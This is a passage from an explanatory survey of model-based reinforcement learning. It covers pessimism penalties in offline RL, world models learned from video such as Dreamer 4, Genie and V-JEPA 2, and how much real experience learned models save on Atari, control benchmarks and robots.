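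true return of the learned policy ≥ true return of π − 2λ × (total discounted u along π's rollouts)

The policy that made the recordings mostly visits states that the model predicts well, so its total u is small. The learned policy should therefore perform at least nearly as well.

In practice the guarantee does not apply. With γ = 0.99, λ would be 99, so an error of only 1% would cancel almost all of the maximum reward for a step. Nobody can measure the true error, either. Yu and colleagues instead set λ by hand, and for u they use the largest standard deviation that any network in an ensemble predicts.

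That estimate can miss errors on untried actions. In the earlier ensemble example, all the networks predicted a standard deviation of about 0.02 for both the cart's familiar push of strength 1 and the untried push of strength 4. This u would penalise both pushes equally, although the networks' average predictions for the strong push ranged from 1.1 to 1.9. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes u in such methods as the disagreement between networks, which would penalise the strong push more.

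*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a hard limit instead of a gradual penalty. It divides state-action pairs into known and unknown ones. An unknown pair leads to an extra state called HALT, which the agent can never leave and where it receives a reward of −κ at every step. Suppose a pair counts as unknown when two networks' predictions differ by more than 0.1. The cart's push of strength 1 is then known, because the predictions differ by 0.02, but the push of strength 4 is unknown, because they differ by 0.8. With κ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the strong push leads to a reward of −1 at every later step, for a discounted total of −9 at the moment of the push.

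A hard limit can lose the most reward when the best policy would reach an unknown pair early. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, this method is guaranteed to lose at most 2/(1 − γ) × γᵀ from leaving out the unknown pairs, where T is the step at which the best policy would first reach one. With γ = 0.9, this bound is about 7 if T = 10 and 0.1 if T = 50. Yu and colleagues point out that a gradual penalty lets the agent take a few risky steps and return to familiar states.

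Newer methods still use the hard limit. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends a rollout when it enters an unreliable region and assigns zero reward from then on. Zero is pessimistic only if the agent could otherwise have earned a positive return. In a task where every step gives a negative reward, ending the rollout would give a higher return than continuing.

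A planner can also apply a penalty. At each step, Spieler and Behnke subtract 0.01 × the mean × the standard deviation of the Q-functions' estimates. If the mean is 50, a standard deviation of 2 gives a penalty of 1, and a standard deviation of 10 gives a penalty of 5. Multiplying by the mean lets one coefficient work for tasks with rewards of different sizes.

### Does disagreement find the errors?

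Pessimism works only if u is large where the model is wrong. In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) tested this on the block-pushing task Push-T, using three predictors trained on DINO-WM's fixed image encoder. They also trained a small network to estimate the block's position from the encodings, so they could compare the predictors' disagreement with their errors in predicting where the block would be.

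For one-step predictions, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.56, so disagreement was a fair guide to which predictions were difficult. Over imagined rollouts, which planners and policies depend on, the correlation fell to 0.22 by step 15. Actions unlike those in the training data, which a search may well pick, made the position error after ten steps 2.6 times as large but disagreement only 1.2 times as large.

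Disagreement was worse at detecting changes in the environment. When the floor became slippery, the position error rose 2.79-fold, but disagreement fell to 0.77 of its usual level. A change in lighting that did not affect how anything moved raised disagreement by 13%.

Khan and Šiljak traced the failure on the slippery floor to the predictors not using the block's past motion. When they replaced the past frames with copies of the current one, which removed all signs of motion, the prediction error changed by at most a few percent. On the normal floor the block moves only while the agent pushes it, so the predictors could be accurate there without using its past motion. On the slippery floor they all made the same mistake, so their predictions agreed. A more varied ensemble would probably not help, because its members would still not use the motion.

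Their predictors received only about 5% as much training as the published DINO-WM model and were tested on a single task. Short training is unlikely to be why they ignored motion, though, because the published model ignored it in the same way.

Comparing each prediction with the image that arrived did reveal the slippery floor, because the prediction error roughly doubled. But the agent can measure this error only after it has acted, which is too late to penalise an imagined rollout.

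### The cost of caution

A penalty also discourages good actions when the model's predictions for them are uncertain. Suppose the robot's battery survives 90% of searches on low charge, but the agent has few records and sets u = 0.3. The penalised value of constant searching is still 16.1, so the agent recharges and earns 16.9 instead of 17.6.

Distance from the recorded data is an especially crude reason to distrust a model's predictions. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that a model's error does not necessarily grow as a rollout moves away from that data, because the model can generalise.

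Yu and colleagues compared their method with MBPO, which has no penalty, on 12 sets of recordings from simulated robots. The penalty raised the average score on 11 of them. The exception was a set from a one-legged robot that mixed expert and weaker behaviour. On a scale where 100 marks an expert, their method scored 23.7 on this set and MBPO scored 56.0, while imitating the recordings scored 111.9.

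Under the guarantee, a pessimistic agent should do about as well as the policy that made its recordings, so the practical penalty clearly failed here. The scores do not show whether the penalty was too high for the expert's actions or too low for bad ones. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) reports more generally that the method often fails to recover expert performance even when the recordings contain it.

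## Can a model be learned from recordings alone?

The strategy-game policy in the previous section depended on about 46,000 real games. Many robots can't safely make even a few hundred attempts, so they have to learn mostly from recordings.

Logged episodes contain observations, actions and rewards, so they can train every part of a world model, but they are scarce. Video without recorded actions is plentiful, since anyone can film a kitchen or upload a game. Developers can add a little of the agent's own experience at the end of training to show what happens when the new policy does things that nobody in the recordings did.

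### What video leaves out

Suppose a video shows the cart being pushed by someone outside the frame, and its velocity rises from 0.5 to 0.95. Friction alone would have reduced the velocity to 0.45, so the push added 0.5. The push could have had strength 1 with k = 0.5, or strength 0.5 with k = 1. The agent can work out the product of push strength and k from the video, but not k itself, which it needs to predict the effect of its own pushes.

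A model fitted to video can also learn the wrong cause. If the person always switches on a lamp before pushing, the model will predict movement whenever the lamp is on. Its predictions will be right for every video of this person, but an agent that plans with it may switch on the lamp and wait for movement. Action labels help only if the recordings vary, because even labelled data can't separate the effect of the lamp from the effect of the push if every push happened with the lamp on.

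### Recovering the actions

One approach is to infer a hidden action from each pair of frames. Google DeepMind's first Genie model (2024) did this with 30,000 hours of internet videos of two-dimensional platform games. One network takes the past frames and the next frame and outputs one of eight codes. A second network reconstructs the next frame from the past frames and the code. Eight codes are too few to describe a whole frame, so the code has to carry what the past frames don't predict, which in a platform game is mostly the player's move. The dynamics model then uses these codes as its actions. A small labelled set is still needed to match the codes to buttons.

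The weakness is that videos contain unpredictable events other than the player's moves. On the damp track, a code might come to mean "the wheels grip" or "the wheels slip". An agent planning with that model could choose to make the wheels grip, which it can't do with the real cart.

OpenAI's VPT, a Minecraft-playing program, used an inverse model instead. Paid players recorded 2,500 hours of play along with their mouse and keyboard actions. The inverse model, trained on these recordings, then labelled 270,000 hours of YouTube videos with actions, and VPT learned to imitate the labelled play.

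Researchers can also train a model on all the video at once and supply actions only where they exist. Hafner and colleagues tested this with Dreamer 4's world model on 2,541 hours of Minecraft recordings from the same paid players. Where they withheld the actions, the network received a learned placeholder and had to allow for any action the player might have taken. They compared 16 generated frames with the real video using two measures of image similarity, and scored the results on a scale where 0% is the result of training with no action labels and 100% is the result with all of them.

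| Hours of video with actions | Pixel accuracy (PSNR) | Structural similarity (SSIM) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53% | 75% |
| 100 | 85% | 100% |

In another test, only video of the game's ordinary landscape had action labels. The model saw the Nether, an underworld of lava and red blocks, and the End, a region of yellow blocks and black towers, only in unlabelled video. It still scored 76% in the Nether and 80% in the End.

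These are strong results for unlabelled video, but the key that moves a player forward does the same thing in all three places. The scores also come from comparing pictures, not decisions. The agent described next learned from recordings that included all the action labels.

### Dreamer 4's world model

Dreamer 4 (September 2025) consists of a tokenizer with 400 million parameters and a transformer with 1.6 billion that predicts the dynamics. The tokenizer compresses each frame from about 691,000 numbers to 8,192. It learns to reconstruct full images from versions with up to 90% of their patches hidden at random, which made the generated videos more consistent in space. The tokenizer then stays fixed while the transformer trains.

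The dynamics model learns to remove noise, like DIAMOND's, but from compressed frames. Training mixes each clean frame with noise,

x = (1 − τ) × noise + τ × clean frame

and the network predicts the clean frame, x̂. To generate a frame, the model starts at τ = 0 and takes four steps of size d = 1/4:

x ← x + (x̂ − x) × d/(1 − τ)

If one of the 8,192 numbers starts at −1 and the network correctly predicts a final value of 2, the number moves to −0.25, 0.5, 1.25 and then 2. In practice the prediction improves with each step, because at the first step the network has only noise and the past as input.

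Diffusion models often take 64 steps or more, and one trained for small steps makes errors when it takes large ones. Dreamer 4's network therefore receives the step size as an input and is trained so that one large step ends where two steps of half the size would. Hafner and colleagues measured the effect of each change on 20-second videos using the Fréchet video distance, which measures how much generated videos differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better.

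| Version | Frames per second on one graphics card | Distance from real video |
|---|---|---|
| 64 steps | 0.8 | 306 |
| 4 steps | 9.1 | 875 |
| 4 steps, trained with step sizes | 9.1 | 329 |
| Also predicts clean frames, with more weight on lightly noised ones | 9.1 | 102 |
| Full model | 21.4 | 57 |

Most diffusion models of this kind predict the direction from the noise to the clean frame. That target contains the noise, and Hafner and colleagues suspect that the fine-grained errors it causes build up from frame to frame. The full model also uses earlier frames in only one of every four layers, which saved computation and improved the videos.

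To limit drift, each frame in a training sequence gets its own noise level, so the network learns to predict from imperfect earlier frames. When the model runs, it adds a little noise to the frames it has already generated, which hides their small flaws. Its input covers only the last 9.6 seconds, so a player who looks away for longer may look back to find a different scene.

### From recordings to a policy

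Dreamer 4 learns in three phases:

1. **Pretraining.** The tokenizer learns from the video, and the dynamics model from the compressed video and its actions.
2. **Agent finetuning.** The transformer receives an extra input naming a task, such as "mine iron ore", and learns to predict the player's next actions and the rewards. The reward comes from events logged in the recordings, such as the moment a player obtained the item.
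3. **Reinforcement learning in imagination.** The transformer generates rollouts from recorded moments, and the λ-return scores them. Only the policy and value outputs change.

Two precautions keep the model from becoming too optimistic. First, the part that predicts the next frame isn't given the task. Otherwise it could learn that a diamond tends to appear when the task is "mine a diamond", whatever the player does. Second, half of the data in the second phase consists of sequences in which a player accomplished a task, but these train only the policy. The dynamics are trained on sequences drawn evenly from all the recordings, including the failures.

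The policy still needs a reason to stay where the model is accurate. Other methods for fixed data subtract a penalty for uncertainty from the reward. Dreamer 4 instead keeps a frozen copy of the policy from the second phase and adds to the loss

0.3 × KL(policy ‖ frozen copy)

This is the same divergence as in the strategy game's anchor, but with its two arguments swapped, and the order matters. If the frozen copy takes some action once in a thousand times and the new policy takes it half the time, the divergence is 2.76. If the new policy instead nearly abandons an action that the copy takes half the time, the divergence is only 0.69. The policy can therefore drop the players' bad habits with a small penalty, but it incurs a large one for adopting an action that the recordings hardly contain.

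### Diamonds from a fixed data set

To find a diamond in Minecraft, a player has to gather wood, craft a series of tools, smelt iron and dig deep underground. This takes an experienced person about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Hafner and colleagues tested Dreamer 4, which had never practised in the real game, alongside other agents. They ran each agent for 1,000 hour-long episodes, each starting in a random world with an empty inventory.

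The table gives the percentage of episodes in which each agent obtained each item. "Imitation" is a policy trained from scratch to copy the players, and "Gemma 3" is Google's vision-language model, trained to do the same. "Before imagination" is Dreamer 4 after its second phase.

| Item | Dreamer 4 | Before imagination | Gemma 3 | Imitation | VPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 99.1 | 99.6 | 98.5 | 97.3 | 84.3 |
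| Planks | 98.9 | 99.6 | 98.3 | 95.7 | 65.3 |
| Crafting table | 98.5 | 99.1 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 4.7 |
| Stick | 98.7 | 98.9 | 97.7 | 95.0 | 52.6 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 96.6 | 97.3 | 94.1 | 86.5 | 0.0 |
| Cobblestone | 95.9 | 97.2 | 91.6 | 83.9 | 6.9 |
| Stone pickaxe | 90.1 | 89.4 | 76.7 | 53.8 | 0.0 |
| Iron ore | 66.7 | 62.9 | 46.3 | 26.5 | 0.1 |
| Furnace | 58.1 | 51.1 | 42.4 | 16.2 | 0.0 |
| Iron ingot | 39.5 | 27.8 | 22.5 | 4.3 | 0.1 |
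| Iron pickaxe | 29.0 | 16.9 | 11.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Diamond | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The agent obtained diamonds in seven of 1,000 episodes, so the true rate could easily be half or twice as high. The evidence that training in imagination helps is firmer for the iron pickaxe, the step before diamonds. It raised the success rate there from 16.9% to 29.0% and cut the average time to get a pickaxe from 17.0 minutes to 13.3. It didn't help with the easy items, which the agent already obtained almost every time.

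Pretraining on video prediction contributed more than imagination did. It raised the success rate for obtaining an iron pickaxe from 0.6% to 16.9%, although the pretrained agent had also seen all the recordings, while the agent trained from scratch had seen only the relevant part.

Dreamer 4 used about a hundredth as much data as VPT, but the two also differed in other ways. Dreamer 4 received sharper images and a hand-written list of 25 subtasks, from collecting ten logs to getting the diamond, while VPT received no tasks. The list explains only part of the gap in performance, because without it, and before training in imagination, Dreamer 4's policy still made a wooden pickaxe in 77.3% of episodes and a stone one in 38.4%, against 0% for VPT.

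Agents that can practise in the game do better. A later version of VPT obtained diamonds after 194,000 hours of play, and DreamerV3, which used simplified crafting controls, did so after 1,400 hours. Hafner and colleagues suggest adding a small amount of corrective online data to Dreamer 4 as a next step.

### Robots that plan toward a picture

Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) separates the two kinds of recording more sharply. Meta describes it as a video-trained model with 1.2 billion parameters that can control robots in new environments. Its encoder learned from about 22 million videos by predicting the encodings of missing parts, not their pixels. Meta then froze the encoder and trained a second network, V-JEPA 2-AC, to predict the next encoding from the current one, the robot arm's position and its movement. The second network trained on less than 62 hours of recordings of a Franka arm, which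 included failures but no rewards or task descriptions.

The robot plans towards a picture of the goal with the cross-entropy method, as LeWorldModel's planner does, and replans after every movement. The review *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that planning takes about 16 seconds per action, while a comparable planner that generates images takes about four minutes.

In two laboratories that do not appear in the training data, the arm came within 4 centimetres of its target position. It succeeded in 65% to 80% of attempts to pick up unfamiliar objects and put them down elsewhere. The model's distance estimates were rough. In one test, the goal was 10 centimetres to the side, but the model rated a movement of about 5 centimetres as best. The direction was right, and replanning after every movement can correct the error in length.

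Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) scaled up this design at Meta in *RoboJEPA*. They trained predictors of 22 million to 8 billion parameters on 6,692 hours of recorded operation by 12 kinds of robot, about a hundred times as much data as V-JEPA 2-AC had. They used a newer frozen encoder, V-JEPA 2.1, because the predictors did not improve predictably with the old one. According to TechTalks' *Why Meta's V-JEPA 2.1 model is a massive step forward* (2026), the new encoder captures fine spatial detail better, which also helps with grasping.

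They tested the largest models on a real Franka arm, next to two policies, π0-FAST and π0.5, that turn images and a written instruction directly into actions:

| Model | Goal | Grasp | Lift an object | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion parameters | Picture | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | Picture | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| π0-FAST | Text | 22% | 12% | 40% |
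| π0.5 | Text | 5% | 0% | 53% |

Zholus and colleagues warn against comparing these results directly, because the goals and the training differ. They suspect that the text-driven policies fail at lifting because the word "lift" is rare in their training data. RoboJEPA's pick-and-place results are lower than those of the older V-JEPA 2-AC, but V-JEPA 2-AC received pictures of the intermediate stages, while RoboJEPA received only one picture of the final result.

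The more useful finding concerns what additional computation buys. Zholus and colleagues measured each model's error over nine predicted steps on unseen scenes, and fitted

error = E + A × C^(α − γ ln C)

where C is the number of operations used in training and the other letters are constants. Fitted to models of up to 2 billion parameters, the curve predicted the errors of the 4- and 8-billion models to within 0.0006 on real-robot recordings. It flattens out at E ≈ 0.22, and the largest models are already close to that floor, so more computation on the same data would help little.

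In a simulated kitchen, abilities appeared in a consistent order. Moving the arm to a position required about 10²⁰ operations, and moving it while holding an object required about three times as many. Reaching around an obstacle began to work at about 10²¹, and pushing an object towards a target at about 10²². The obstacle task also required training on longer rollouts. Smaller models often beat larger ones when trained on two-step rollouts, but success rose steadily with computation when the rollouts had ten steps.

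An encoder can also learn from actions directly. In *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) added an inverse model to a LeWorldModel-style design, training the encoder so that the action between two consecutive encodings can be predicted from them. They also tied the encodings to the robot's measured position and motion. Success reached 98% in Push-T and 87% in the cube task. Tying the encodings to these measurements improved planning on all four tasks they tried, but web video doesn't include such measurements.

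### General simulators

The Genie models are meant to simulate any environment. Genie 2 (December 2024) turned a single image into a three-dimensional scene that a person or an AI agent could play with keyboard and mouse, according to Google DeepMind (2024). Genie 3 (August 2025) generated scenes that lasted a few minutes, but The Decoder listed restricted agent actions and unreliable simulation of several agents among its limits. Hafner and colleagues couldn't include Genie 3 in their Minecraft tests because it offered only camera movement and one general "interact" button.

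On 27 October 2026, Hadsell, Rivas and Qi announced *Genie 4*. It generates a scene in real time from text or an image, now with sound and speech. Users move and turn the camera with a keyboard and mouse, and type to change the weather or add characters. Google DeepMind reports that objects collide, water flows and people move naturally. A Gemini model breaks complicated events into steps and adjusts them as the scene develops.

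According to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page, details and objects can drift, especially in longer sessions or after several complex edits, and interactions between several agents remain an open problem. The page puts continuous interaction at around a minute, while Gangwar (2026) reports in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* that a scene can stay consistent for up to two minutes.

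Google DeepMind has not reported training an agent in Genie 4. Its page lists this as a future application and gives the game-playing agent SIMA as an example (the Gemini-based second version is described in *SIMA 2*, 2025). In the one robotics experiment on the page, Gemini 4 Argon writes a plan for a task, and Genie 4 receives the steps as captions while it renders the scene. A caption such as "the gripper lifts the cup" already states the outcome, so the experiment doesn't test whether Genie 4 can show a policy the results of its own motor commands.

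### Does broad video supply the dynamics?

The case for broad video is that most events don't depend on who is acting. Cups fall and doors swing the same way for everyone, so a model can learn these things from anybody's video and then needs only a few hours of labelled data to connect them to its own controls. Dreamer 4's label tests and V-JEPA 2-AC's 62 hours both fit this view.

The opposing argument is that a plausible picture may not be the correct response to an action. Wang and colleagues build their survey on this distinction, noting that a model may generate plausible futures without predicting what an action changes, and may predict that without improving any decision. GroundedDream's overestimates of robot success are one example, and Minecraft provides a clearer one. Hafner and colleagues asked a person to carry out 16 tasks, such as building a wall or rowing a boat, inside several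 learned versions of the game. The person could complete 14 in Dreamer 4 but only five in the large version of Oasis, an earlier Minecraft model. After the player had placed a few blocks, Oasis would fill in a large structure that the player had never built. Players who place a few blocks often do go on to build something, so the structure is a plausible continuation of the video, but it is not what the player's actions would have produced in the game.

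Oasis was also trained on Minecraft recordings, so training on the right game does not by itself prevent the error. The effects of contact seem to be the hardest thing to learn. RoboJEPA's encoder was trained on broad video from the start, yet predicting how a pushed object moves took about a hundred times as much training on robot data as predicting how the arm moves. A model can apparently learn from broad video to describe scenes well and to predict much of their ordinary motion. It still has to learn the effects of contact from recordings with actions, preferably including some of the robot's own failures. Guo and colleagues used such failures to correct a pretrained video model that predicted success too often.

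## How much real experience does a learned model save?

An agent's use of real experience is usually measured by its sample efficiency, meaning how few real steps it needs to reach a given score. Plaat, Kosters and Preuss (2023), in *High-accuracy model-based reinforcement learning, a survey*, explain that a simple model-free agent uses each transition for one update and then discards it, while a model fitted to that transition can supply many updates. They add that a large neural network may need so many transitions to become accurate that this cancels the saving.

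How large the saving looks depends on the score one picks. DMLab is a set of 30 tasks in three-dimensional mazes and rooms, and IMPALA is a model-free agent. In the results that Hafner and colleagues collected, each task's score is a percentage of a human's, capped at 100:

| Agent | Real steps | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 million | 35.9 |
| IMPALA | 100 million | 31.0 |
| DreamerV3 | 100 million | 71.4 |
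| IMPALA | 1 billion | 66.3 |
| IMPALA | 10 billion | 85.1 |

DreamerV3 needed at most a tenth as many steps as IMPALA to score about 66, though IMPALA was not designed to save data. This table does not show whether DreamerV3 would ever reach 85.

Computing time matters too, because more computation can reduce the real experience an agent needs. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, the *Nature* version of the DreamerV3 paper, reports that larger networks and more updates per real step both reduced the number of steps needed. It also reports that PPO ran about ten times faster than DreamerV3 at one common setting. In a fast simulator, PPO can therefore take about ten times as many steps in the same time.

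The ranking of agents can depend on how their full learning curves are summarised. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) compares an agent called Wayfarer with DreamerV3 on a set of hard Atari games over 200 million frames. Wayfarer compared better with DreamerV3 when performance was measured by the area under the whole curve, which rewards early learning, than by the average over the last tenth of training. Measured by area, it matched or beat DreamerV3 on every summary statistic.

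### One configuration, more than 150 tasks

Most reinforcement learning programs need retuning for each new kind of task, and the steps spent on tuning rarely appear in the published count. DreamerV3 used the same settings for eight groups of tasks. These are some of the scores from the preprint, where the rival is the strongest specialised method listed:

| Tasks | Real steps | DreamerV3 | Rival | PPO |
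|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 Atari games (median, % of human) | 200 million | 830 | MuZero, 693 | 180 |
| 16 games with random levels (ProcGen) | 50 million | 66.0 | PPG, 64.9 | 42.8 |
| 18 control tasks, given positions and speeds | 500,000 | 871 | DMPO, 801 | 94 |
| 20 control tasks, given images | 1 million | 861 | DrQ-v2, 770 | 94 |

DreamerV3 has a large lead over PPO everywhere, but its lead over the best specialised method can be tiny. This is the case on ProcGen, where the preprint has only one DreamerV3 training run per game.

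A learned model does not help an agent that never finds a reward to model. In the puzzle Deep Sea, the agent must make the same unrewarding choice many times in a row to reach the reward. With two options at each step, random play succeeds once in 1,024 attempts over ten steps and about once in a billion over 30. DreamerV3 scored 0 on Deep Sea, while Bootstrapped DQN, a model-free method that explores using an ensemble of value functions, scored a perfect 1.

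All ten DreamerV3 agents trained on Minecraft found a diamond within 100 million steps, without human recordings, and no PPO, Rainbow or IMPALA agent did. But at the end of training, the DreamerV3 agents obtained diamonds in only 0.4% of episodes. The 100 million steps equal 1,400 hours of play, or 58 days. Scientific American (2025) gives nine days, which matches the computing time on one graphics card with 64 copies of the game running in parallel.

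The researchers also made blocks break faster than in the normal game, where breaking one requires holding a button for hundreds of steps. An untrained policy choosing among 25 actions would practically never do that.

### Two hours of Atari

Researchers usually use the Atari 100k benchmark to compare agents that take images as input. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) states that its 26 games do not require advanced exploration or memory. A score of 1 matches human performance.

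| Agent | Type | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Model-free | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| SimPLe | Policy trained in a video model | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| SPR | Model-free, predicts its own future encodings | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| DreamerV3 | Policy trained in imagination | 1.25 | 0.49 |
| EfficientZero | Tree search in a learned model | 1.90 | 1.09 |
| BBF | Model-free, predicts its own future encodings | 2.25 | 0.92 |

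The first five rows come from Hafner and colleagues, and the BBF figures come from *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026). DreamerV3's mean is higher than the 1.10 quoted earlier because the 1.10 comes from an older set of results.

*Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (July 2025) named EfficientZero V2, which also searches a tree in its model, as the best agent on this benchmark. EfficientZero V2's developers had reported a mean score of about 2.4 and a median of about 1.3. So the best agent was model-based, but a model-free agent was close behind it and far ahead of every agent that uses its model only to train a policy in imagination.

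A few games can strongly affect the mean. For DreamerV3, *Boxing*, *Krull* and *Up N Down* account for more than half of the total over 26 games, with scores of about 6.8, 6.2 and 4.2. The test settings also differ between agents. EfficientZero cuts episodes short, which gives it more varied data. Several agents, but not DreamerV3, treat the loss of a life as the end of an episode. Hafner and colleagues list eight such differences and consider a direct comparison with EfficientZero difficult.

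The interquartile mean is steadier, but it still depends on how much computation an agent spends on each real step, so no single score should be called an algorithm's sample efficiency. BBF has an interquartile mean of 1.045 in the source for the table above and 0.84 in Feigenbaum and colleagues' tests, which made fewer updates per step to save computing time. Feigenbaum and colleagues also combined five copies of BBF, each with its own network and replay buffer, and averaged their value estimates. This raised the score to 0.96 with no extra play, at about eight times the computing time. One network of similar total size took 14 times as long and scored 0.72.

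Better models still reduce the amount of real experience needed. A common fault in models that represent each frame as tokens is that objects vanish, double or turn into something else. *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* (Kim, Sun and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by treating each token of the next frame as either a copy of a token from the previous frame or a new one, and finding the best overall assignment. The network and its training stay the same.

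An agent using a learned model with copying was tested on Craftax-classic, a two-dimensional survival game with crafting and enemies. After a million steps, it earned 72.5% of the maximum return, compared with 68.5% for the same model without copying, 53.2% for DreamerV3 and 65.0% for human experts. Copying helped more at half a million steps, when the agent earned 63.1% with it and 54.3% without it. The human experts still scored higher than the agent on a second measure that gives more weight to rare achievements, with 50.5% against 35.6%.

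### Robots

Saving steps of real experience matters most on a physical robot. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI* that each attempt uses time, equipment and energy, and often needs a person to supervise and reset the scene. A failure may also break something.

PILCO learned a real cart-pole task from seconds of experience, but that task had only a handful of state variables. *DayDreamer* (Wu, Escontrela and colleagues, 2022) applied the Dreamer method to four robots without using a simulator. A four-legged robot started on its back and learned to roll over, stand and walk in one hour, without anyone resetting it. Given the same hour on that robot, the model-free method SAC learned to roll over but not to stand. When the researchers began pushing the Dreamer-trained robot, it adapted within ten minutes. Two robot arms learned to pick up objects and move them between bins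 from camera images in eight to ten hours.

Despite that comparison, the model may not have been essential. In the same year, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine's *A Walk in the Park* taught the same type of robot to walk in about 20 minutes with a carefully regularised model-free method that made many updates per step. The tasks differed, since their robot had a separate controller to get it back on its feet after a fall. Still, SAC's failure in DayDreamer evidently did not reflect a general limit of model-free learning.

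Recent robot work starts from demonstrations and a large pretrained model, so its hours of real experience are not comparable with DayDreamer's. The AgiBot system described earlier, for example, needed about eight hours for harder tasks, but it started with human demonstrations.

### Replay does some of the same work

*When to Use Parametric Models in Reinforcement Learning?* (van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides, 2019) compares learned models with replay buffers. Like a learned model, a replay buffer lets an agent improve its value estimates through extra computation, without new data. For a state and action the agent has recorded, the buffer returns what really happened, while a fitted model returns an approximation.

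The can-collecting robot shows how close the two can be. Out of ten searches on low charge, the battery survived seven. Planning with the fitted table gives searching a value of

0.7 × (2 + 0.9 × 15.3) + 0.3 × (−3 + 0.9 × 16.9) ≈ 14.7

if the robot follows the best policy afterwards. Suppose the agent instead replays the ten records over and over with a small step size. Seven of them pull the estimate towards 15.7 and three towards 12.3, and it settles at the same 14.7. The table added nothing that the records didn't contain.

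Van Hasselt and colleagues predicted that a model would not beat experience replay if it was used only to generate transitions from recorded states for an otherwise model-free learner. They tested this on Atari 100k by having Rainbow, a model-free agent, update more often per real step. The modified Rainbow outperformed SimPLe, the leading model-based agent at the time, with far less computation. They still expected models to help with looking ahead before acting, and with working backwards from a surprising reward to the states that could have led to it.

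Later evidence on this prediction is mixed. In Janner and colleagues' tests, extra updates alone did not replace the imagined data. But newer evidence from Atari suggests that a world model does less than its name implies. Lu and colleagues trained new policies from scratch inside the finished world models of five agents. Scores in the real game of Pong range from −21 to 21.

| Agent | Original policy | New policy trained in the finished model |
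|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

In some of the imagined Pong games, the ball disappeared or changed direction for no reason. The new policies did worse than the originals in 22 to 26 of the 26 games, depending on which of the four agents was tested. Each agent had only one training run, but a pattern this consistent is unlikely to be luck.

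Lu and colleagues suggest that the model may mainly provide local data augmentation, producing variations on recent real play that help the current policy a little before the next refit corrects the model. If so, these agents use the model more like experience replay than like a simulator that others could reuse. The paper's freezing tests supported this hypothesis only in part, because freezing hurt some agents and not others.

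### A saving on one benchmark, a loss on another

MBPO greatly reduced the amount of real experience needed in its developers' tests on simulated robots from OpenAI's Gym. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024), in *Stealing That Free Lunch*, ran it and a related method on the DeepMind Control Suite, which has similar robots and the same physics engine. The advantage disappeared there, and on most of the new tasks, adding imagined transitions made the agent perform worse than plain SAC.

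A year later they and Culbertson published a partial repair, *Fixing That Free Lunch*, which traced the failure to two choices that happen to be harmless in Gym. The model's state and reward targets were on very different scales, which led the value function to underestimate returns, and the form of the state target made the predictions noisier than necessary. With both changed, MBPO beat SAC on five of seven hard tasks. The original failure is therefore weak evidence against imagined data in principle, but it shows how much a developer can tune to one benchmark without noticing.

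The reverse also happens. TD-MPC2 does very well on the Control Suite, and Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *NASDAQ*, found it far behind on Gym. They compared model-based and model-free agents on 87 environments:

| Agent | How it uses predictions | Gym (5 tasks) | Control, positions (28) | Control, images (28) | Atari 100k (26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Trains a policy in imagination | 0.66 | 530 | 463 | 1.25 |
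| TD-MPC2 | Plans before each action | 0.36 | 783 | 492 | not run |
| MR.Q | Only to learn good encodings | 1.50 | 791 | 598 | 0.91 |
| NASDAQ | Only to learn good encodings | 1.79 | 805 | 606 | 0.93 |
| NASDAQ, predictions removed | Not at all | 1.55 | 744 | 422 | 0.38 |

Gym scores are relative to a version of the model-free method TD3. NASDAQ is Liu and colleagues' own method, so its narrow wins are less informative than the wide gaps. DreamerV3 trails the model-free methods on all three sets of control tasks and leads on Atari, where its network is about 40 times the size of NASDAQ's. DreamerV3 beat DrQ-v2 861 to 770 on Hafner and colleagues' 20 image-based control tasks, but lost 463 to 510 on the 28 here.

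### Predicting without imagining

*Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) introduces MR.Q, which trains an encoder so that the encoding of a state and action predicts the next state's encoding, the reward and whether the episode ends, over a few steps. MR.Q uses these predictions only to train the encoder. It then trains a value function and a policy on real transitions, with the encodings as input, and never plans or trains on imagined states.

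In the last two rows of the table, removing the predictions lowers the score only slightly when the agent receives positions and speeds, which already describe the state well. With images the score drops sharply, by more than half on Atari. Liu and colleagues found that predicting the next observation a single step ahead accounted for most of the difference. When an image agent with a world model beats one without, a good part of the gain may therefore come from learning which information in the images matters. BBF's place near the top of the Atari table fits this explanation, because it also trains its network to predict future encodings.

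Whether to call these agents model-free is partly a matter of taste, because they fit something like a transition function but never query it. As a result, their prediction errors can't compound over a rollout, but the agents also can't look ahead.

### When a model is worth fitting

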